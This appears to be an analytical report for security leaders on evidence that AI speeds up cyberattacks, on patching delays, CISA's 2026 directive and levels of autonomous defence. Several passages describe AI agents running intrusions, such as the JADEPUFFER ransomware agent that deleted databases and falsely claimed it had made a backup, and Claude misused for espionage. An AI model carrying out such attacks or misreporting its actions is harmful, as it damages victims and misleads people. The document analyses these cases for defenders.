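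Some malware uses AI for reconnaissance after infecting a machine. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident response business Mandiant, describes a password-stealing program that checked infected machines for AI tools that were already installed (Kutscher, 2026). It then used those tools with prewritten prompts to search for configuration files.

### Finding flaws

"Discovering flaws" can mean finding a flaw nobody knew about, or finding that a particular company hasn't fixed a known one. In the hotel example, the researcher did the first and the company's scanner did the second. There is a lot of evidence from investigated intrusions that AI helps attackers with known flaws, but very little that it finds new ones for them.

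The exploits that worked for UAT-10147 all used flaws for which patches already existed. When the group tried harder attacks, AI was not enough for it to succeed. The group spent ten days trying and failing to crack a 512-bit encryption key, a size mathematicians first broke in 1999. It also tried at least five methods against a Vietnamese government mapping server, but Talos could confirm only that the group downloaded two packages of mapping data containing usernames, which it then used to guess passwords.

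Anthropic's espionage case is the best evidence on the other side. Claude found flaws in the targets' systems by itself and wrote exploits for them. In the timed example, this took one to four hours. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these flaws was new to the software's maker. Some may have been mistakes in a company's own web applications, which no public list of flaws would include, so Claude would have had to discover them itself.

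Intrusions provide little evidence of whether attackers use AI to find new flaws. An investigator can usually tell which flaw an intruder used, but not how the intruder learned of it or how long the search took. Attackers also have little reason to look for new flaws while so many old ones remain unpatched. Researchers' use of AI to hunt for flaws is better evidence of what the models can find, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws criminals find first.

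Faster discovery would also leave many break-ins unaffected. Kutscher reports that exploits were the most common way in, used in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Intruders also used phone calls that tricked staff (11%) and access left over from an earlier break-in (10%). Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) finds that weaknesses in how organizations manage identities, such as stolen passwords and login tokens, played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations.

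### The attack itself

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) is the most detailed record of an AI agent at work inside a victim's systems. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security company, which gave the attacker the name JADEPUFFER. Clark calls the case the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish.

The attacker entered through a known flaw in an internet-facing server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications. The agent searched the server for passwords and keys, looked around the internal network, and set the server to report back every 30 minutes. It then attacked the real target, a separate production database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and whole databases, and left a ransom note.

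The agent created an administrator account but failed to log in with it. It tested two possible causes at the same time, found the problem, and sent a 15-line correction 31 seconds after the failed login. The next attempt worked. Clark argues convincingly that a person would need much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the fix. The agent also recovered from other failures, with a fix suited to each problem.

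Sysdig infers that an AI was in control from the more than 600 separate commands and scripts it captured. They were full of plain-language comments explaining the purpose of each action, which people rarely write in throwaway commands. The agent also read text on the target and acted on its meaning, which a simple scanner could not have done. The payment address in the ransom note is much weaker evidence. Clark cites it because it appears as an example in Bitcoin documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from memory. But the address also belongs to a live account, and Clark acknowledges that the attacker may have supplied it.

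Nobody outside the operation knows how much of the work people did. Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions and never found out where the agent got the administrator password for the database. A person may have chosen the target and supplied the password. The security company Expel responded to the claim in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), which says the attacker exploited the flaw and the language model did the rest.

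The agent botched the extortion. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. It also wrote that it had backed up the data before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. A fast, careless agent may be bad at extortion and still do as much damage as a competent one.

JADEPUFFER's 31 seconds cover one step of an intrusion. The best figure for a whole intrusion comes from Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published in September 2026. In that case, a human attacker set the goals and made the main decisions while several AI agents did the work. The agents mapped a company's systems, collected passwords from its code, took over its administrator accounts, and used the company's own AI services for the next stages. They finished in under ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that the same work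 would normally take human operators about two weeks.

Counting every hour, the agents' ten hours was about 34 times as fast as two weeks, but if two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, they were about eight times as fast. The two weeks is also Unit 42's estimate of how long several expert teams working together would need, since nobody carried out the same attack by hand. AI's involvement is much more certain. The attacker mentioned it during ransom negotiations, and the agents left behind files they had used to pass information to one another.

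Palo Alto Networks' latest figures come from intrusions between July and September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*, from December 2, reports that agents issued a command every 1.4 seconds, compared with 23.9 seconds for a person. That would make them 17 times as fast, or 1,600% faster. The article also reports that the agents issued more than 800 commands in 140 minutes, or about one every 10.5 seconds, which is little more than twice as fast as a person. Perhaps 1.4 seconds is the usual gap within a burst of commands, and the longer average includes pauses for planning by the model or its operator. If so, the smaller speedup is a better guide to how soon a whole attack ends.

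The article adds that people still drive most attacks, by writing the agents' instructions and changing them as the work goes on. But Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers using Cairn, an open-source agent program, to carry out intrusions autonomously.

Reports of AI in attacks on major targets continued into December. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) covers findings by the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky about hackers who use two AI platforms, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. US officials believe ARTEX played a part in recent intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, according to *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026). If they are right, AI-assisted attacks have reached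 some of the best-defended organizations in the world, though that doesn't show how much time AI saved.

### Twenty-two seconds and 14 days

Single cases can show what is possible, but the best source for what is normal is Mandiant's 2026 report, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. Two of its numbers seem to conflict.

The first concerns attacks in which one group of criminals breaks in and hands the access to another, which steals data or demands a ransom. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher says this is because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so there is hardly anything left to hand over. Criminals could have made that arrangement without AI.

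An attack also lasts longer than the 22 seconds, because the second group still has to find its way around the network and do whatever it came to do. But the figure means a security team can no longer leave a minor malware alert until the next day. Kutscher recommends treating such alerts as signs of a second, more serious intrusion.

The other number, the median time an intruder spends in a network before being detected, rose from 11 days to 14. Spies want to stay hidden, and the median for espionage was 122 days, the same as for cases in which North Korean IT workers got hired under false pretenses. Faster ransomware attacks would tend to lower the overall median, because a ransom note tells the victim about the break-in, but an increase in these longer cases could still raise it. Kutscher thinks the rise probably reflects attackers' growing skill at avoiding detection. AI could be helping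 with that, but the median can't isolate its effect from other causes.

The 14 days may be the more important of the two for defenders, because a system can't contain an intruder it hasn't detected, however quickly it is allowed to act. In at least half of Mandiant's cases, detection took far longer than any reasonable approval process would.

Mandiant's Kutscher writes that attackers are using AI to speed up their work, and that some malware queries language models while it runs to evade detection. But Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and it traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organizational failures. This is the strongest evidence against Kai's account because it covers so many investigations, but it is getting old, since Unit 42's and Sysdig's cases are from 2026.

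In its incident report, Unit 42 says the fastest attacks stole data four times as quickly in 2025 and presents this as a measurable effect of AI. But the fastest attacks are by definition unusual, and better tools, better planning and faster connections could also have contributed.

### Familiar attacks, done faster

Research published around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 mostly agreed that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already face, as summarized in THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). Steve Wallin of IBM later expressed a similar view in an interview with SecurityWeek, reported in Townsend's *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (2026).

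The cases fit this well. JADEPUFFER relied on a login bypass from 2021 and a default key that had been public since 2020. The attacker in Unit 42's ten-hour case needed no zero-day. The espionage group that used Claude relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools and did most of its own programming to connect them to the model.

In mid-2026, Andy Piazza, who heads threat intelligence at Unit 42, said in its *AI, Automation and Attacks* that he had seen no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities. He explained that the ways of breaking into a computer depend on that computer's technology, whatever tools the attacker uses. He also thought the media made AI-enabled attacks seem more prominent than they were. His colleague Richard Emerson put more weight on how sophisticated and scalable the use of AI was becoming.

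*AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports another Unit 42 result that supports Piazza. Of 405 malware samples with links to AI, only 12 (3%) had reached machines in real use. That figure would mean more alongside the rate for malware written by people, much of which also never reaches a victim. Unit 42 also can't see every machine, so the count may be low.

Unit 42 also gave a more worried assessment in August. CyberScoop reports that Rubin, speaking for the company at a briefing, said the most advanced AI models had broken a period of relative balance between attackers and defenders. Rubin and Piazza can both be right, because Piazza was describing what attackers had done so far and Rubin was describing what the models could allow them to do. However, the company sells defenses, so Rubin's warning is more useful to it than Piazza's account.

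If the methods are familiar, so are the defenses against them. In the ten-hour attack, the agents tried to plant backdoors in the files that set up the company's cloud systems, but a rule blocking unapproved changes to those files stopped them. The attack's speed didn't matter because the rule worked without anyone having to respond. Defenses that depend on a person noticing and reacting are more vulnerable to fast attacks. A team that would have caught a two-week intrusion on its third day will miss one that ends overnight, even if the intruder uses the same methods.

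### Are AI attacks easier to notice?

Antova, Kai's chief executive, has said that AI attacks are often "extremely noisy". A noisy attack leaves many traces, such as failed logins, error messages and bursts of requests. An AI agent that tries every way into a system will set off more alerts than a careful human attacker who tries one.

There is good evidence that many agents behave like this. JADEPUFFER's agent sent hundreds of commands and explained itself as it went. Unit 42 advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of requests, many logins at once, and rapid switching between refused and accepted attempts. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), the source of the 1.4-second figure, also reports that agents left distinct traces while using standard tools.

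Check Point, another security company, disagrees. In a statement published by IT Voice, it argues that commands run by AI look like a skilled person's work, so a victim that relies on spotting odd behavior will miss some attacks. Every AI-run operation in its own report was discovered through the attackers' mistakes or AI companies' monitoring, not the victims' defenses. That matches two of the main cases here, since Anthropic caught the espionage group on its own service and UAT-10147 left a server open. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes logs of attackers' prompts to AI tools, which Talos collected from the attackers' own machines.

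The known cases can't settle this, because an AI attack quiet enough to escape notice would not be among them. An attacker can also make an AI agent quieter by telling it to work more slowly and try fewer things. UAT-10147 used AI to help develop a backdoor meant to blind the victim's security software. Antova's remark is probably true of the attacks caught so far, but it would be risky to plan on it staying true.

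A noisy attack is easier to stop only if the defender notices it and responds quickly. A burst of failed logins at 2 a.m. is a useful warning if a system flags it and a response follows by morning, but it does little good if the alert waits in a queue behind thousands of others. This is a fair argument for automatic detection, and for automatic first steps such as cutting off a suspicious account.

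### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

The claim about reconnaissance is well supported. Attackers in several independent cases used AI agents for this work, which suits agents because it involves reading a lot of output and mistakes do the attacker little harm. But there is no fair comparison between agents and a skilled person using ordinary scanners, so nobody can say how much time AI saves.

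The evidence that attackers are using AI to work faster is strong in individual cases but weak for attacks in general. AI agents can correct their own mistakes in seconds and have completed a large intrusion in under ten hours. But in the fullest set of investigations, from 2025, investigators didn't attribute that year's breaches to AI, and the sharpest increase in speed came from criminals cooperating more closely. Findings for 2026 might be quite different.

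Faster discovery of flaws is the speedup with the least evidence from intrusions. AI helps attackers find organizations that haven't fixed an old flaw, and Claude found some flaws in its targets' systems, but none of these investigations establishes that attackers used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

The clearest examples of AI speeding up attacks come from after the break-in, whereas Kai's main product finds and fixes flaws before anyone breaks in. The examples therefore support containing intruders quickly more than they support patching without approval. The case for faster patching depends more on how soon attackers can exploit a flaw once it becomes known, and on how many flaws there are to fix.

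## Do attackers have the advantage, as most of the CISOs believe?

In Kai's survey, 63% of CISOs said that attackers have the advantage. One way to check is to compare how soon attackers exploit a flaw with how soon organizations fix it. Researchers have measured both, and attackers are faster on the flaws they exploit. But those are a small share of all flaws, and the most quoted figures make the attackers' lead look larger than it is.

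### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Google publishes the best-known figures on time to exploit, which its analysts define as the average number of days between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw. The number is negative if exploitation came first. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days for 2018, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. Between 2018 and 2024, the average fell to 44 days, then 32, and then 5 for 2023, according to Information Security Buzz.

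Some security companies conclude from the negative time-to-exploit figures that patching can no longer keep up. After the mean reached −1, Lammerts (2025) wrote in *Understanding the new negative time-to-exploit* that the race was over and defenders had lost. His company, Hadrian, sells continuous testing of its customers' defenses. His conclusion doesn't follow, because very different sets of flaws can have the same mean.

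Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch comes out, and three others 5, 10 and 17 days after theirs. The mean is (−60 + 5 + 10 + 17) / 4 = −7 days, the same as Google's estimate for 2025, even though attackers first exploit three of the four flaws after the patch.

| Invented flaw | First exploitation | Company that patches on day 9 | Company that patches on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
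| A | Day −60 | Too late | Too late |
| B | Day 5 | Too late | In time |
| C | Day 10 | In time | In time |
| D | Day 17 | In time | In time |

The hotel chain in the earlier example took nine days to patch, so it would be safe from C and D but not from B. A company that patches in three days would be safe from all three. No patching speed could have prevented the first attacks on flaw A. If those attacks had begun 160 days before the patch, the mean would be −32 days, but both companies would be just as safe from B, C and D.

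Fast patching has some value even for flaw A. Google's measure stops at the first known victim worldwide, when attackers have usually not yet reached most of the organizations that have the flaw. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before there was a patch, and Help Net Security reports that three more exploited it after Microsoft released one. A company that patched immediately could have avoided attacks by those three.

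The invented example makes patching look more effective than Google's real samples do. Google's Mandiant analysts studied 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, and 97 of them (70%) were zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attackers had therefore exploited most of the sample before the patches came out, even though the mean that year was still five days *after* the patch. The 63-day mean was misleading too. In research on 2018 and 2019, Mandiant found that most exploitation came before the patch or within a few days of it. The typical case has therefore changed much less than a fall from 63 to −7 suggests. Much of the fall probably comes from the slowest cases, since attackers used to take many months to exploit some flaws.

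Zero-days have not surged either. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, all within the range of recent years.

Google's samples are also small. Lammerts reports that the figure for 2024 is based on 112 flaws, in a year when about 41,000 were published. The date of first exploitation is often uncertain too, because victims frequently don't disclose it or give only a month or a quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. And an estimate for 2025 that Google published in 2026 can't include flaws that attackers will first exploit in 2027. Including them would raise the mean.

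Other companies count differently and get different answers. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, starts from the day a flaw becomes public. Its *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* gives a mean of 42 days to known exploitation but a median of 5, so a few slow cases pull up the mean. *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, from the threat intelligence company Flashpoint, reports that the mean fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. If Flashpoint grouped flaws by the year they became public, part of that drop was inevitable, because by the end of 2025 attackers had had at least five years to start exploiting a flaw from 2020 but at most one year for a flaw from 2025.

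The most recent data come from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyzes the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

| Source | Starting point | Days to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
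| Google, 2025 | Release of the patch | Mean −7 (estimate) |
| Tenable, October 2025 | Disclosure | Mean 42, median 5 |
| Flashpoint, 2025 | Disclosure | Mean 44 |
| Garrity, first half of 2026 | Publication in the public catalog | Median 80 |

The sources disagree just as much about what share of flaws attackers exploit before defenders can act, which matters more for patching than the average does. The share was 70% in Google's 2023 sample. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 23% of VulnCheck's flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. Flashpoint reports that over 80% of the exploited flaws it tracked over four years were already public when exploited. VulnCheck's list includes many flaws in website software such as WordPress plugins. It also adds old flaws whenever evidence of exploitation turns up, which gives slow cases more weight. For a large company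 without many WordPress sites, the share is probably between VulnCheck's and Google's. If so, faster patching could prevent a good part of the attacks that use software flaws, but far from all.

### How soon organizations fix it

The best-known measurements of repair come from the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study by the American telecom company Verizon. It covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Its repair figures concern the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose to 43 days. CISA officials quoted these numbers in a blog post covered in CyberScoop's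 *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives the previous year's figure as 32 days, though it calls both figures means. It adds that the median organization had about 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier.

These are poor results for flaws that attackers are known to be using. The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31% in Verizon's study, CyberScoop reports. Exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years.

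*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail from Qualys, a security company that supplied repair data to Verizon. It counts instances, so one flaw on 50 machines is 50 instances. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. Of the 2025 instances, 9% stayed open with no prospect of repair. Yet the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days.

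The medians of nine days and 43 days can both be right, because a flaw isn't fully remediated until the last server is fixed. Suppose the hotel chain runs its file-sharing program on 20 servers and patches 19 of them in the first nine days. The median server was fixed quickly, but an attacker needs only the remaining one, perhaps an old machine that nobody remembers owning. The difference between the two medians suggests that a lot of the delay comes from stragglers like this, and a company can reduce that delay by knowing what machines it has.

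Abbasi blames the worse result in 2025 on volume. Instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and those still open at day 28 grew from 31 million to 184 million. He cites Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for repair, a limit on any process that depends on human checks, maintenance windows and approvals. Like Kai, he concludes that only autonomous remediation can close the gap. Qualys sells remediation tools, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

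His numbers don't fit a fixed limit very well. In the first of the four years, 45% of instances (31 million of 68.7 million) were still open at day 28, and by 2025 the share was 35%. Organizations closed about 38 million instances within 28 days in the first year and about 343 million in the last, nine times as many. Some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, but a process that had already reached its limit couldn't have improved this much. The data doesn't show how much of the delay comes from approval rather than investigation, testing or waiting for a quiet hour.

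The measurements roughly match what the CISOs said about themselves, or are a little worse. Sixty percent told Kai that a critical flaw takes more than a week to fix, which fits Qualys's median of nine days. But companies usually fix less urgent flaws more slowly, so if a typical large company still had 35% of its known exploited flaws open after 28 days, well over half of the CISOs should have said that at least a quarter of their flaws stay open longer than 30 days. Only 48% did. Either large companies fix flaws faster than the organizations in Qualys's data, or some CISOs overestimate how quickly their companies fix them.

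Verizon's 43 days and Google's −7 measure periods that end at different events, so the 50-day difference between them does not show how far defenders are behind. Google's period ends at the first victim anywhere, and Verizon's ends when an organization has fixed its last machine. Qualys's 35% is better evidence that attackers are ahead, because it counts machines that were still vulnerable four weeks after CISA had confirmed that attackers were using the flaw.

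### More flaws, few of them exploited

The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number of security flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. By its count, the share of flaws that attackers exploit had fallen to 1.4% in the first half of the year.

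Garrity calculated this share by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited by the number newly published in the same six months. It had been 2.7% in late 2023. The share fell because the number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of exploited ones rose by 10%. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, almost the same as for the first half of 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

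The low share is only partly reassuring. If it was still 1.4% when the total passed 100,000, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws by then, compared with 495 in the first half of the year. Garrity also warns that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so attackers may yet exploit many more of this year's flaws. The data through June is good evidence that the surge in new flaws had not yet caused a surge in attacks, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

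Flaws found with AI don't seem to be more dangerous than others. Of the 1,061 that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

Anthropic has the largest public record of AI-found flaws. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and records the results in a public ledger. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that in early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, while another 4,866 had gone to the programs' maintainers without being marked as fixed. About 4% of the flaws in those two groups had therefore been marked as fixed.

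VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, which gives less than 1%. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't seen. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. Findings therefore wait first at Anthropic, where people have to confirm that they are real, and then at the projects that have to write the patches.

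The ledger probably undercounts fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger had 202. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German technology site, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers. It points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. There may be many such fixes, since Anthropic wrote in an earlier progress report that a Palo Alto Networks release had contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

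Many of the findings matter less than they first appear to. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. Maintainers have to read all 34 to find the 15 that matter.

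Letting machines install patches without approval would not shorten any of these delays, because companies have nothing to install until a maintainer writes the patch. Until then, the most a CISO can do is block or switch off the affected feature. But once the maintainers catch up, thousands of new patches will arrive at companies that already leave a third of the most urgent instances open for a month.

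### Choosing what to fix

Because attackers exploit so few flaws, choosing the right ones to fix can matter as much as working faster. Suppose a company has 10,000 open flaws and attackers will eventually exploit 140 of them, or 1.4%. If its staff have time to fix 2,000 and choose them at random, they will fix about 28 of the 140. If they instead fix only 500, using a ranking that puts 80% of the 140 in that group, they will fix 112, or four times as many, while fixing a quarter as many flaws overall.

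No ranking is known to be that good, but some clues are useful. Among flaws disclosed in 2023, Mandiant's analysts knew of real attacks on 28% of those with a published exploit and 42% of those covered in the media. Both figures are many times the rate for flaws in general. The analysts presented the remaining 72% and 58%, which had no known attacks, as a warning against relying on such signals. A published exploit is still a good reason to move a flaw up the list. Media coverage is harder to interpret because journalists often write about a flaw after attackers have used it.

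The most reliable clue is that attackers are already using the flaw, but a company that waits for that evidence may be among the first victims. Abbasi reports that the best organizations don't wait for CISA's listing. In 2025, organizations closed 63.7 million instances before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024. The total number of instances grew faster, so the share closed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

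### The American directive

On June 10, 2026, CISA made this kind of ranking compulsory for federal civilian agencies with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The directive doesn't apply to national security systems. CISA encourages private companies to follow it but doesn't require them to.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the urgency of each flaw by four questions:

- Asset exposure: is the machine with the flaw publicly exposed?
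- KEV status: is the flaw in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Exploit automation: can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Technical impact: does the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every cataloged flaw, so an agency only has to work out which of its machines are exposed. In the hotel example, that means working out whether outsiders can reach the server.

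The answers determine whether the agency must fix the flaw within a set time or may defer it. If all four point to the highest risk, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether an attacker has already broken in. The check matters for flaw A because a patch installed on the first day doesn't remove an intruder who arrived two months earlier.

CISA's stated reason for the directive is that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and its possible exploitation. The wording is cautious, and the directive would make sense without AI, since the KEV catalog already existed and agencies had more flaws than they could fix. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* gives another reason for patching exposed machines first. CISA has observed that once attackers are inside a network, they mostly move around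 by misusing legitimate tools, which patches don't prevent.

The directive relaxes many deadlines to tighten a few. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters on the day of its release that CISA had analyzed one large federal agency and found that 1% of its flaws fell into the group with a three-day deadline, while 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. AFCEA, an association for people who work in defense communications, applies these numbers to federal agencies in general, but CyberScoop's report of the briefing is more specific, so a single agency is the safer reading. CISA hasn't published the analysis, which tested only how the rules would sort the flaws, not whether the agency could meet the deadlines.

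If 1% is typical, it weakens the argument that there are too many urgent fixes for people to approve. An agency with 10,000 open flaws would have 100 in the three-day group, and one approval can cover the same patch on every machine. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA and is now at the security company runZero, expects much more than 1% of flaws to get three-day deadlines. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them today. Garrity welcomed the directive, which follows the approach his company sells.

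Agencies had 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines, so there are no compliance figures yet. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its matching rules (FedRAMP, 2026). The directive does not bind other contractors directly, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with those who run federal systems, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The directive will therefore affect some large private companies.

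### Will AI favor defenders in the end?

Alspach reports Antova's prediction of a "permanent advantage" for defenders within 12 to 18 months without an argument for why it would last.

There is a reasonable case that defenders have the advantage. The maker of a program can run a model on its own code before release and remove the flaws the model finds. This protects every customer at once, and an attacker with the same model has to find something it missed. Makers may also get the strongest models first, as Glasswing's partners did. Garrity, who thinks Anthropic has exaggerated the danger of AI-found flaws, argues that access to advanced models currently helps defenders strengthen software more than it helps attackers find flaws before the makers do.

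Web browsers provide some evidence that this can work, even without AI. Browser makers have spent years making their products harder to attack, and browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025, a far smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. The researchers think the hardening worked, though attackers may also have become better at hiding. But business software and equipment accounted for 48% of zero-days, the highest share so far, and many of those flaws were in security and networking devices. Defenders seem to have gained a lasting advantage in browsers, but not overall.

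Most of the arguments against Antova's prediction concern repair. The security researcher Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the many flaws Glasswing had found had been patched (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He also faulted Anthropic for not releasing enough detail for others to check its claims. The experts Todd interviewed for *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* said in October that finding flaws at AI speed helps defenders but that repair remains the bottleneck. Attackers, who will also have stronger models, can find and exploit the flaws that remain unrepaired. Even after a repair, they can learn from the patch, and AI can help them do so faster.

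Companies also keep adding new software, including AI software. VulnCheck recorded 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. Defenders would have a permanent advantage only if software makers kept removing flaws faster than they and their customers added new ones.

Charrier and colleagues at Google expect AI to speed up attackers' reconnaissance, search for flaws and writing of exploits, and also to help defenders find and patch flaws before anyone uses them, but they don't say which side will gain more. CISA's official position is more pessimistic about the near term. Its officials wrote in June that defenders were "already struggling to keep up" and that AI was vastly increasing the pace at which flaws are discovered. Neither Google's analysts nor CISA forecasts which side will be ahead in 2028.

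Antova's eighteen-month timetable looks too short for most organizations. In Qualys's data, the share of urgent instances still open after 28 days fell for two years and then rose in 2025, before most of the AI-found flaws arrived. Organizations would have to reverse that rise while also working through the new patches. Defenders are likely to gain the advantage sooner in software that updates itself, such as browsers and phones, because a fix reaches most users within days of its release. A hospital that has to test every patch on a 15-year-old scanner will wait much longer, however good the models are at finding flaws.

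## How does an autonomous defense system work?

Security companies call very different products autonomous. For a CISO, the main difference is when, if ever, a person can stop a change. Most products follow one of four arrangements, which the table applies to the hotel chain's unpatched file-sharing server.

| Arrangement | What the system does about the server | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
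| Recommends | Lists the patch as something the staff should install | The flaw stays open |
| Waits for approval | Prepares the update and requests approval | The flaw stays open |
| Acts unless stopped | Gives notice that it will install the patch at 2 a.m. | The system installs the patch |
| Reports afterwards | Installs the patch, then notifies the staff | The patch is already in place |

An employee can refuse the patch under either system, but if the employee doesn't respond, a system that waits for approval leaves the patch uninstalled, while one that acts unless stopped installs it. If the only person on duty is asleep or has 400 such notices to read, a system that acts unless stopped works much like one that reports afterwards. Autonomous defense, in which no person approves each action, therefore includes both of these systems but not one that waits for approval.

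Researchers have drawn up similar scales, but they sometimes define the same term differently. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), "human-in-the-loop" means that a system can't complete any task without a person's involvement or confirmation. "Human-on-the-loop" means that it normally works alone but people can override it, as with a spam filter. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), which has five levels for security teams, uses "human-in-the-loop" for agents that carry out defined tasks alone and involve analysts only in exceptional cases. A CISO whose vendor promises a human in the loop should ask what the product does when no analyst responds.

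Other scales measure what a system can do rather than what a company permits it to do. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the six levels used for self-driving cars and places most real security tools in the middle. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI agents have achieved on real software, also uses six levels. An agent reaches the second-highest level by completing a task on a given target without human help, and the highest by also choosing its own targets. Having a person check the result afterwards doesn't lower the rating, so an agent could rank near the top even at a company that never lets it release a fix without approval.

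The answers to Kai's survey only partly match the four arrangements. A company that automates only asset discovery and prioritization has, at most, a system that makes recommendations. The 32% who allow automated remediation have autonomous defense if Campus Technology and THE Journal are right that no human approves the actions. SecurityInfoWatch's wording is looser, and under it some of them may have systems that wait for approval. "Mostly machine-led" doesn't match any arrangement because it doesn't specify who approves the result. The published answers also don't distinguish companies whose staff can object in time from those whose staff only read a report.

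### Automatic defense before language models

Since the early 2000s, companies have used intrusion prevention systems to block attacks without human approval. These systems compare network traffic with signatures (patterns taken from known attacks), drop whatever matches, and report it afterwards. They can act without approval because each action is small and follows an exact rule, but they miss attacks that match no signature.

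In the 2010s, security teams added playbooks, scripts that set out a response in advance. A playbook for a suspicious email might look up the sender, delete the message from every mailbox, and open a ticket. The tools that run playbooks often wait for an analyst's approval before critical actions, and *A Unified Framework* places them in the middle of its five levels. An engineer has to foresee each situation and write the steps for it, and a playbook can fail when another program changes its data format.

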